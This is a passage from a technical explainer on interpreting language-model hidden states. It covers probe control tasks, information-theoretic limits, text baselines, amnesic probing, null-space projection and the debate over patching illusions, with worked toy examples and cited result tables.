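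The first control gives every position in the reasoning a fixed random label. Scores are areas under the ROC curve, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen successful state above a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 25 tasks, the real probe scores 0.836 and the control probe 0.615. The difference, called selectivity, is 0.221. Another control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. It scores 0.552, a selectivity of 0.284. Position clearly helps the probe a little, but most of what the probe detects is something else.

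Researchers can also choose test cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, tested whether a model's token embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the network, record if a word begins with a vowel sound. Since spelling usually indicates this, they trained a linear classifier only on words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified 41 out of 41 correctly for a Llama model, 39 out of 41 for a Qwen model and 49 out of 50 for a Gemma model. A similar test for "York" would use prompts such as "The Superdome is located in", where the correct continuation is "New Orleans". A probe that had learned only what usually follows "New" would wrongly predict "York".

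### Untrained networks and other comparisons

A researcher can also randomise the network instead of the labels. The result shows how much the probe can learn from input that an untrained network has merely mixed together. In part-of-speech tagging, the probe often still labels almost every word correctly. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scores 96.3% on the untrained version of ELMo. On a different set of texts, Voita and Titov found 97.8% for the trained network's first contextual layer and 95.7% for an untrained one. The corresponding code lengths, 192 and 294 kilobits, are much further apart.

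Both of these untrained networks keep ELMo's trained word vectors, which could matter a good deal for future tokens. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) searches language models for a small set of weights that reproduces bigram predictions, such as "York" after "New". In Pythia 160M, a small open model, the best set's predictions correlate with the true bigram statistics at 0.964. The correlation drops to 0.787 if all the model's weights are random, but is 0.965 if the input and output token vectors are trained and only the other weights are random. Choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training, as is fitting a probe, so an untrained network with trained embeddings may give the probe nearly everything it needs to learn common word pairs. That makes it a demanding control for the shortcut of predicting "York" from "New" alone. A control network whose embeddings are also random could make the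 trained network look better than it should.

Studies of look-ahead probes have mostly relied on other comparisons. Ma and Rui cite Hewitt and Liang's warning about memorising but run no control task. For couplets, they compare probes of the same form at different positions. *LightMTP* compares models, using linear probes that predict tokens 1 to 20 positions ahead, with the same text positions for every model. The number of weights in the probe cannot explain a difference in either design, at least within one model or between models of the same dimensions. A difference in how easily the probe can recognise the current token could still explain one, as it did between ELMo's layers.

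*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a stricter comparison for a game-playing agent. Linear probes with 10,240 parameters predict the agent's action up to ten steps ahead from its internal state, and the baseline is a probe trained on the agent's raw observation of the game. The probes on the internal state do only slightly better. Much smaller probes on the same agent predicted other aspects of its future behaviour well, so the large probes' poor results probably reflect how the agent stores information about its future actions rather than a lack of probe capacity.

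More capacity doesn't guarantee a higher score in language models either. *Internal Planning in Language Models* uses a probe with a hidden layer on a small model trained on an artificial language of 32 tokens. The probe receives the states from all layers and all earlier positions, but it clearly beats random guessing only for the next token. The paper argues that this sets an upper limit on how well a linear probe can do, because a linear probe is a special case of the larger one. That is true of the best possible probe of each kind, but a larger probe trained on limited data can do worse than a linear one, so its failure doesn't show that a linear probe would also fail.

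## What the text alone already predicts

Control tasks measure how much a probe can learn by itself, but a probe can also succeed because the answer is easy to infer from the text. Anyone who reads "Madison Square Garden" in the prompt can guess "York" without looking inside GPT-J. In information-theoretic terms, a hidden state can't hold more information about the continuation than the prompt does, and it almost certainly holds as much. Finding future information in a hidden state is therefore unsurprising. It would be more interesting if the state held that information in a form that is easier to read than the text.

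### No more than the prompt holds

The entropy of a later token $Y$ measures how uncertain it is, in bits: $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$. If $Y$ is equally likely to be either of two tokens, its entropy is 1 bit. The mutual information $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces that uncertainty.

Suppose a test set contains only the Madison Square Garden prompt and the Superdome prompt, equally often. Under greedy decoding, the model writes "York" at k = 2 after the first and "Orleans" after the second, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. The prompt $S$ determines the word, so $H(Y \mid S) = 0$ and $I(S;Y)$ is also 1 bit. The whole greedy continuation is a function of the prompt, so the prompt also contains all the information about the token at k = 200.

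The hidden state $h$ is another function of the prompt, and the data-processing inequality therefore applies:

$$I(h;Y) \le I(S;Y)$$

Processing can lose information but cannot add any. In the example, $h$ carries 1 bit if the two prompts produce different states and 0 bits if they produce the same state.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* assumes that no two sentences produce the same state, so some function can turn a state back into its sentence. Applying the inequality in that direction as well gives $I(h;Y) \ge I(S;Y)$, so the two are equal. The paper is about BERT and labels such as parts of speech, but the argument applies equally to future tokens.

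The paper uses this reasoning to argue against restricting the probe. A probe's average loss can't fall below $H(Y \mid h)$, so $H(Y)$ minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should pick the most accurate one, however large. This is the opposite of preferring probes with high selectivity. The argument is right if the aim is to estimate mutual information, but it leaves little reason to probe, since the state and the text are already known to hold the same amount of information about $Y$. The paper accepts this and suggests that future work define "ease of extraction" instead.

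The paper's experiment shows how far real probes are from perfect ones. It compares BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. In theory, BERT's states hold at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors. But the best of 50 trained probes recovered more from BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish it recovered less from BERT than from fastText, by 4.2% of the total entropy, because the probe couldn't learn from finite data to extract all the information in BERT's states.

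### Can one state identify the whole prompt?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove the uniqueness assumption for transformers that generate text from left to right. They show that, with probability one, the map from a prompt to the final-layer state at its last token is injective, meaning that different prompts always give different states.

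The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the network's weights. If the network's components are smooth enough (real-analytic), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw has no chance of landing in. A single choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case, and one always exists, for instance with an attention head that attends almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ. Randomly drawn starting weights therefore separate the prompts, and Nikolaou and colleagues prove that gradient descent doesn't undo this in any finite number of steps.

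They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state. Two prompts could still share a state if two tokens have identical embeddings, or if the weights or activations are rounded, which the proof doesn't cover. But a state has enough room for a typical context. GPT-J's 4,096 numbers hold 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, and the average context in Pal and colleagues' experiment, 518 tokens, takes about 8,100 bits.

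The result means that the final state at "in" determines the entire greedy continuation. A decoder could recover the prompt from the state, run GPT-J on it, and score 100% at k = 200, but that score would be evidence only that GPT-J is deterministic. The theorem also holds for random weights, so an untrained network's state identifies the prompt just as well and contains just as much information about what the trained GPT-J would write. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a network that has computed "York" from one that has only stored the prompt.

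Injectivity also doesn't make the information easy to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues recover exact prompts with an algorithm that tries vocabulary tokens one at a time at the first position until the resulting state matches the given one, then repeats this at each later position. But the algorithm needs the states at every position of a layer, and their paper leaves efficient recovery from a single state to future work.

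*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers are not strictly invertible, because attention and normalisation can map different vectors to the same output. They are invertible only over the inputs that actual token sequences produce. In practice, the paper counts a model as invertible if someone can find a usable inverse, a much stricter standard than a proof that one exists.

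### What sampling changes

Sampling adds randomness that can't be predicted from the prompt. Suppose a model must report a coin toss, and gives "heads" a probability of 0.51 and "tails" 0.49. A probe that reads a state computed before the draw can predict the word correctly at most 51% of the time. Under greedy decoding, the same model always writes "heads", so a probe could be right every time even though the model barely prefers "heads" to "tails".

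The data-processing inequality still holds, but the prompt now contains less than $H(Y)$ bits about the later token. The same bound applies to probes trained on web text, as in *LightMTP*, where a human writer's choices replace the random draws.

### Information that a probe can use

An intercepted message in code has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt it. It is useless to a reader who can't. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a measure that depends on the reader. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors the reader may use, such as all linear softmax probes. The lowest average loss that any of them can reach is

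$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest loss without seeing $X$. The usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The definition requires that predictors in $\mathcal{V}$ can ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For a future-token probe, usable information is the loss of the best constant guess minus the loss of the best probe in $\mathcal{V}$.

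As a small example, imagine a hidden state with only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and four equally likely cases:

| a | b | a × b | Later word |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | York |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | York |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | Orleans |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | Orleans |

The two numbers together determine the word, so the mutual information is 1 bit, but a linear probe can use none of it. Whatever weights the probe puts on $a$ and $b$, its average score is the same for the two "York" cases as for the two "Orleans" cases, so its best prediction gives each word a probability of one half. Its loss is then 1 bit, the same as without the state, so the usable information is 0.

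Now suppose the next layer computes $a \times b$. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but a linear probe can read the word from the sign of the product, with a loss as close to zero as we like. The usable information has risen from 0 to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues emphasise that computation can create usable information in this way, although by the data-processing inequality it cannot increase mutual information.

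This supports part of the intuition behind probing. If a linear probe can read "York" from the state but not from a comparable encoding of the prompt, then the network has done some of the computation needed to get from the arena to the city. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives a version of the measure that fits this comparison. It measures the information a predictor can use in one variable beyond what a second variable provides, which here would be the text. The result depends on which predictors are allowed. If every function is allowed, the state has no advantage over the text.

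### Predictors that see only the text

A researcher can train one predictor on the hidden state and another on the text up to the same point, with the same labels. The choice of text predictor matters a good deal. A bigram table, the baseline for GPT-J at k = 2, uses only one token, so it cannot use the full phrase "Madison Square Garden". If the hidden-state predictor beats the table, the state reflects more than the last token, but a text predictor given the whole prompt would probably beat the table too. A classifier based on word counts uses "Madison", "Square" and "Garden", but not their order.

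A more demanding baseline trains a probe on the states of a second language model, which reads the same text but doesn't write the continuation. If this probe predicts GPT-J's later words as well as a probe on GPT-J's own states, the text alone was enough to predict them. If the probe on GPT-J's states does better, something specific to GPT-J accounts for the difference. That might be preparation for the later word, or just habits of phrasing that GPT-J's states reflect more clearly than the second model's.

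A text predictor can also be too strong to serve as a good baseline. A much larger model might predict "York" from the prompt better than any probe on GPT-J could, but this wouldn't show that GPT-J had not prepared the word. Text baselines test whether a probe's success is evidence of anything beyond what the text already predicts. When a baseline matches the probe, it remains unknown what the network does.

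### The next event in a story

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) apply such baselines to story events in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They gave the prompt "Write a long story" to four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters and sampled 500 stories from each. GPT-6 Sol then marked 23,355 main events and gave each at least one of three labels: a change within a character, in relations between characters, or in the story's world. Three human annotators checked the marked events in 30 of the stories, and a majority accepted 91.9% of them.

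These labels don't depend on the plot, so the same probe can work across stories. At the end of each event, a linear probe reads the hidden state and predicts the labels of the next event, the one after that, and so on. The text predictors use embeddings from Google's gemini-embedding-2, which turns a text into 3,072 numbers. One input is the embedding of the whole story so far, and the other is the average of the embeddings of its successive chunks. Both go through the same kind of linear predictor as the hidden states.

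The score is average precision, which is 1 if every event with a given label ranks above every event without it, and equals the label's frequency if the predictor gives every event the same score. Jung and colleagues average it over the three labels and define predictive advantage as the probe's score minus the better of the two embedding scores. For the next event, the scores are:

| Model | Hidden state | Better embedding | Last three sentences | Word counts | Length so far | Constant guess |
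|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.701 | 0.611 | 0.622 | 0.539 | 0.541 | 0.472 |
| Qwen | 0.643 | 0.602 | 0.609 | 0.542 | 0.520 | 0.430 |
| Gemma | 0.754 | 0.673 | 0.653 | 0.608 | 0.590 | 0.473 |
| Mistral | 0.656 | 0.575 | 0.590 | 0.528 | 0.513 | 0.466 |

The hidden states outperform the better embedding in all four models, by 0.041 to 0.090. But that embedding alone achieves 57% to 81% of the probe's improvement over a constant guess. Even the length of the story so far helps, presumably because some kinds of event are more common near the beginning or the end.

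For events further ahead, the conclusion depends on the baseline. The probe does significantly better than a constant guess for at least four events ahead in every model, and for nine in Gemma, but it significantly beats the embeddings only for the next event. Six events ahead, Gemma's probe beats the constant guess by 0.104, while the better embedding beats the probe by 0.043. A researcher with only the constant baseline might have concluded that Gemma looks nine events ahead. An attentive reader could get much of that signal from the story, since an unresolved quarrel, for example, makes a later change in a relationship more likely, whoever is writing.

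The advantage for the next event is harder to explain away, but Jung and colleagues note that stronger text predictors haven't been tested and that the result doesn't show the text lacks the information. By the data-processing inequality, the text must contain it. The embedding model also differs from the story-writing models in its training and purpose. Hidden states from a similar model reading the same story would be a better comparison, because they would show how much of the advantage comes from being the writer.

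Jung and colleagues also tried steering. They took the direction that the probe uses to predict a change in relationships and added it to OLMo's hidden states in one layer at every step of the story. At 16 times the normal spread of states along that direction, the share of such events rose by 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting the direction lowered it by 24.4. At 32 times, the changes were +26.1 and −32.7 points. A random direction lowered the share by 6.6 and 7.8 points at these strengths, so the probe's direction clearly had an effect of its own. Adding the probe's direction at 16 times also reduced changes within characters by 7.0 points and changes in the world by 9.8. At 32 times, seven of the 100 stories contained no events.

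The same method failed in Gemma. At eight times the normal spread, adding and subtracting the direction both lowered the share, and most of the stories degenerated; at 16 and 32 times, all of them did. Yet the probe predicted changes in relationships almost equally well for Gemma (0.673) and OLMo (0.679). The probe's score was therefore a poor guide to whether its direction would control the property it predicted.

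The OLMo result isn't strong evidence of lookahead either. Jung and colleagues added the direction at every token, so it may have made each sentence more concerned with relationships as the model wrote it. Events about relationships would then become more common even if no state represented the next event in advance. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that the state at the end of one event determines the next event.

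### Mutual information between learned codes

*Internal Planning in Language Models* estimates mutual information between hidden states instead of using a probe. The states contain too many numbers for a direct estimate to be practical, so the paper trains an encoder to compress a set of states into one of a few hundred codes, and a decoder to reconstruct the states from the code. One code summarises the model's computation on the whole prompt, in every layer but the last. Another summarises the final-layer state from which the model later produces a particular token. The paper counts how often each pair of codes occurs together and computes the mutual information from the counts.

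The models are small transformers trained separately on each task. On an artificial grammar, the mutual information between the prompt's code and a future token's state is highest for the next token and falls to about a fifth of that value by k = 11. In the other task, the prompt lists a graph's connections in random order, and the model must write the nodes on a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Here the mutual information doesn't decline steadily. On short paths with two intermediate nodes, the prompt's code is more informative about the second node than about the first. The paper suggests that the model may work backwards from the goal, or that the second node is less uncertain.

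Each graph has two correct paths, and the paper also tests whether the prompt's code reflects the one the model doesn't write. In a model trained to predict the next token, the code shares 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with a false path that never reaches the goal. On longer paths, with four intermediate nodes, the ratio drops to 1.45. In a model trained to predict several tokens at once, the ratios are 6.29 on the shorter paths and 1.82 on the longer ones. Both kinds of path appear in the prompt, so the comparison suggests that the code favours paths that reach the goal. It doesn't show that the model compared the two correct paths.

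The paper describes its method as free from the confounding that a trained probe introduces. This is fair for the encoders, which learn only to reconstruct states. They are not given the pairings of prompts with later tokens, so they can't memorise that "York" follows "New". But the table of counts does record such pairings, and it works like a small probe that looks up the first code and predicts the second. With 256 codes for the prompt and 64 for the later state, as in the horizon experiments, the table has 16,384 cells. Its capacity is not zero, but it is fixed and modest, which is an improvement on 206 million weights. By the paper's formula, the bias from limited data is about 11,600/N bits for N examples, or 0.12 bits with 100,000.

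The larger difficulty is how much the encoder compresses the states. For short paths, it reduces an average of 591,360 numbers to one of 256 codes, which can carry at most 8 bits. The reconstruction error is 0.75, on a scale where predicting all zeros would give 1. The paper acknowledges that its estimates depend on how the encoder represents the states, and it relies only on comparisons within an experiment. It also tests the method on artificial data with known mutual information, where the estimates are in the right order and approach the true values as the number of codes grows.

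With learned codes, the result depends on what an encoder keeps rather than on what a probe can extract. Under greedy decoding, the uncompressed prompt states determine every later state, so the true mutual information would be as high as possible at every distance. The decline on the grammar task must therefore come partly from information the compression discards, much as a linear probe's decline comes partly from information that weighted sums can't recover.

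The paper's objections to probes also apply in part to its own measure, mutual information. One objection is that a probe's loss depends on how variable the target is. A target that never changes gives a loss of zero, even though there is nothing to know about it. Usable information solves that case by comparing the probe's loss with the loss of a constant guess. The paper then shows that rescaling a numerical target can inflate usable information by any amount. This is a problem for probes that predict hidden states, but not for those that predict tokens, which have no scale. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the later code, so if the states for the second node on a path vary more than those for the first, the second node can score higher for that reason alone.

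## Testing whether a network uses what it encodes

Probe scores, selectivity and usable information all describe what a hidden state contains. To find out whether the network uses any of it, a researcher has to change either the data the network learns from or the states it computes.

### Properties that could not help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, changed the data. They trained networks to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Verb tense might help with this task, so they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, where tense can't help to distinguish one answer from another. This left 69,652 of the 392,702 training pairs in the standard MultiNLI dataset. They trained a comparison network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.

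They then froze both networks and trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and again for its object. If networks encoded only what their training task rewarded, the probes should have done worse on the restricted networks. These are the accuracies for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states over the sentence, in per cent, where guessing would score 50:

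| Property | Ordinary training data | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The restricted network never fell more than 2.6 points behind across four kinds of network and three properties. The probe can't have got its scores by memorising words, because the words that reveal the property in the test sentences never appeared in the probe's training sentences.

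Most of the information came from the word vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors and trained on all of MultiNLI, the same network's score for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The lower score was again about the same whether or not tense could help the network with its task.

An artificial task partly answers the objection that a network that sees only the past tense has no reason to discard tense either. The networks read strings of a's and b's and judged whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c into a random half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer, and a probe could still detect it well above chance. Detection was worse in networks with fewer hidden units, perhaps because they have less room for irrelevant information.

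These are small networks of older kinds, either recurrent or simply adding up word vectors, rather than transformers. The design is also hard to apply to a model like GPT-J, which predicts all kinds of text, because almost any information will help somewhere. But the basic point still applies to GPT-J, whose state at "in" may contain "York" whether or not that information is useful there.

### Removing a property from the states

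In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) changed the hidden states instead. If a network uses a property, deleting it from those states should make the network's predictions worse. They tested this on BERT, a 2018 transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, rather than writing from left to right.

Their deletion method comes from *Null It Out* (2020) and is called iterative null-space projection. It works as follows.

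1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states. Its weights pick out one or more directions in the space of states.
2. Remove the part of every state that lies along those directions. The remainder lies in the classifier's null space, the set of vectors that the weights turn into zero.
3. Train a new classifier on the remainder and remove its directions as well.
4. Stop when a new classifier can do no better than always guessing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues allowed it a margin of one percentage point.

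For a single direction $w$ of length 1, the projection is

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

If $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, the classifier's score is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. Subtracting $2w$ from $h$ leaves $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$, whose score is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. One projection rarely removes all the information, because other directions often carry part of it and a new classifier can find them.

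Removing hundreds of directions would damage any network, whatever those directions encoded. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed equally many random directions. The property matters only if removing it does more harm than this. These are their results for BERT's last layer, where the intact model identifies 94% of words correctly. BERT could see the word in question in this test, which is why the figure is so high. All columns except the number of directions are in per cent:

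| Property | Most common label | Probe | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
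| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Part-of-speech information clearly matters to BERT's predictions. Removing the 12 tags lowers accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. In a second test, which hid the word from BERT, the drop was mostly in small grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. For grammatical relations, the comparison with random directions gives weaker evidence. A state in BERT has 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing, and random removal is nearly as harmful.

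A probe can find where phrases start with 85% accuracy, 26 points above the baseline, but removing this information doesn't hurt BERT's predictions when the word is visible. When the word is hidden, removal lowers accuracy by about one point. BERT may also have used the information in an earlier layer. Removing it from the middle layers did affect the predictions there, so a null result at one layer doesn't show that the whole network makes no use of a property.

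Elazar and colleagues also report that a property's probe accuracy barely correlates with its importance to the predictions (a rank correlation of about 0.09, p = 0.87). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with only six properties a correlation would have to reach nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant. Raw probe accuracy is also a poor measure, since a probe for types of name would score 86% by always giving the same answer. If we subtract the most common label's share from each probe score in the table, the rank correlation with the loss in word accuracy is 0.77. The phrase boundaries still show that a decodable property can be unimportant, but we can't tell from this experiment how often that happens.

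### What later work changed

Removal can leave some of the targeted information behind, or it can also take out other information carried by the same directions. Elazar and colleagues checked for the second problem by giving the model the removed label back as an extra input and retraining its output step. Accuracy returned to 93% or more for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%.

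Elazar and colleagues point out that null-space projection removes only linear information, so it misses a property that the network stores in a form no weighted sum can read. After they removed linear information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. A later layer can make information linear again, as multiplying two numbers made "York" readable in the earlier example.

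Other researchers have since found erasure methods that do less damage to other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) finds that a single projection, based on the average states of the two groups, hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of null-space projection and disturbs the rest of the space less. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reruns amnesic probing with this single projection and with LEACE, another targeted method for erasing linear information. Both pass its checks for damage to other information, which the original projection fails. The exact numbers in the BERT table are therefore less reliable than the general method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still warns that erasure can leave traces of a concept or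 damage neighbouring ones.

The gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses also appears in newer models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studies a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the hidden states of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The paper splits the hidden states into many features and ranks them twice, by how closely they align with the probe and by how strongly they affect the model's answer. The two rankings overlap by only about 12%. Removing features that rank high on both flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

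A model can also use information that a probe mostly fails to read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the states at the objects' positions flips the answer, even though probes recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, a probe can read the count from the states at those positions, but patching them no longer affects the answer. Elazar and colleagues assume that a model can't use a property if a probe for it performs at chance. The middle-layer results show that this assumption doesn't always hold for probes of limited power.

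### Necessary and sufficient

Removing the information, called ablation, tests whether the network needs it. Suppose a researcher erases "York" from GPT-J's state at "in", and the model can no longer write "York" but still can after comparable random damage. Then the information in that state was necessary for writing "York" on that prompt.

Patching and steering test whether a change to the state is *sufficient* to change the output, given everything else in the run. In the Superdome swap, a switch to "Orleans" would show that the copied state was sufficient on that prompt, though it might not be on another. The particular word also matters, because nearly any damage could stop a model from writing "York" but few kinds would make it write "Orleans".

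The two tests can give different results. A network might write "York" if the word is encoded at either "Garden" or "in". Erasing it at "in" would then have no effect, because the copy at "Garden" is enough. But adding a copy at "in" would produce "York" in a run that has neither. Conversely, erasing a signal that a name comes next may prevent the network from writing "York", even though adding that signal would not make it write that particular name.

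Even when a probe is informative, intervening along its direction may have no reliable effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) finds informative probes in Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that handle both text and images. Intervening along the probed direction has a clear, spatially specific effect in Chameleon-7B but no reliable effect in BAGEL.

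### Backups and unnatural states

A network may also compensate for the damage. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a finding by McGrath and colleagues that some later parts of a language model are normally inactive on a task but take over when a researcher disables an earlier part. The disabled part then looks useless even though the network normally relies on it. The same can happen with "York" without a backup part, because the model can still work out the word from "Madison Square Garden" in the prompt. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use a state, unless the researcher also blocks the other routes to the prediction.

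An intervention can give a false positive when it produces states that the network would never compute by itself. Later layers never learned to handle such states, so their output may not reflect how the network normally works. Each projection shortens the state a little, as *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes, and enough projections would reduce it to zero. Steering at high strength can also produce unnatural states, and it led Gemma to write degenerate stories in Jung and colleagues' experiments. Copying a complete state from another run reduces this risk because the network really produced that state, though the states around it still come from a different prompt.

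### A direction that is normally idle

Makelov and colleagues describe a subtler false positive, which can occur when a researcher patches only one direction of a state. Their example is a network that copies a number $x$ from input to output by way of three hidden numbers:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

Only $h_3$ contributes to the output. The first number also equals $x$, but its output weight is zero, and the second has an output weight of 2 but is always zero.

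Now consider the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the first two numbers. A linear probe along $v$ gets $x/\sqrt{2}$, so it decodes the input perfectly. To patch along $v$, we give the state the same component along $v$ as a state from another run has, and leave the rest alone. Suppose the current input is 1 and the other run's input is 5:

| Intervention | Hidden numbers | Output |
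|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Patch $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Patch along $v$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Patch both $h_1$ and $h_2$ completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Project $v$ out | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |

The difference between the two states is (4, 0, 4). Its component along $v$ is (2, 2, 0), and adding this to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input had been 5. The patch turns a difference in $h_1$, which doesn't affect the output, into a change in $h_2$, which does. In ordinary runs $h_2$ never changes, so the network never uses this route.

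The direction can therefore be decoded and steered, but the network doesn't normally use it. Ablation doesn't reveal this, because projecting $v$ out gives an output of 0, exactly as deleting $h_3$ would (last row). Patching $h_1$ and $h_2$ completely does reveal it, because the output stays at 1 even though the patch transfers everything the two numbers contain about the other input.

### The same problem in GPT-2

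Makelov and colleagues looked for idle directions in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store and John hands over some milk. The text breaks off just before the name of the person who receives it, and the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention in the middle layers records which of the two names came first, and that attention in later layers uses this record to pick the right name. A feed-forward network between them seemed to contribute very little.

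Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as desired. Patching along the direction it found inside the feed-forward network reduced GPT-2's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. (The preference is the difference between the two names' scores before the softmax, so a reduction of more than 100% would reverse it.) The reduction was only 13.5% after removing the part of the direction that the feed-forward network's output weights map to zero. Patching the entire feed-forward network strengthened the preference by 8%. The toy network shows the same pattern, where patching along one mixed direction works and replacing everything doesn't.

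By contrast, patching along a direction in the full hidden state after the same layer reduced the preference by 140.7%, or by 127.5% without the part of the direction that the relevant later attention ignores. Patching the whole state reduced it by 123.6%. Makelov and colleagues recommend intervening on the full hidden state because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through it.

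Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply Makelov and colleagues' test, which removes the part of a direction that the output weights map to zero, to $h_3$ in the toy network. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into that part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test even $h_3$, which produces the whole output, would count as illusory.

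The output of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If we stretch it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5. Doing the same for $v$ also gives 5, and at its reduced length $v$ gives 2.6, which is closer to the full effect than the real route's 1.8. The test therefore fails to pick out the idle direction in this network with or without stretching, so Wu and colleagues' criticism of the test holds. Makelov and colleagues say that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating its three hidden numbers gives $v$ the role of $h_3$. They think the distinction is meaningful in GPT-2, where attention and feed-forward networks are separate components with different functions.

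Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the feed-forward direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A large reduction in preference can leave the prediction unchanged. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the preference for it over the other name halves, but it is still the predicted name. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several parts of a network often share a job and that three parts with an effect of this size would together change the prediction. In a separate experiment on facts, such as making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may not work for anything else. This seems right, but the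 objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

The remaining dispute is about what counts as an explanation. The feed-forward network could contain two real signals about the order of the names that normally cancel out, and patching one of them would then reveal something true about the network. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they find such directions even after replacing the feed-forward network's weights with random ones, which suggests that the directions come from geometry rather than from anything GPT-2 learned. The dispute doesn't matter to someone who only wants to control the output. To judge whether the network *uses* a signal, I would give the most weight to the full patch, which suggests that GPT-2 doesn't rely on this one.

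### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

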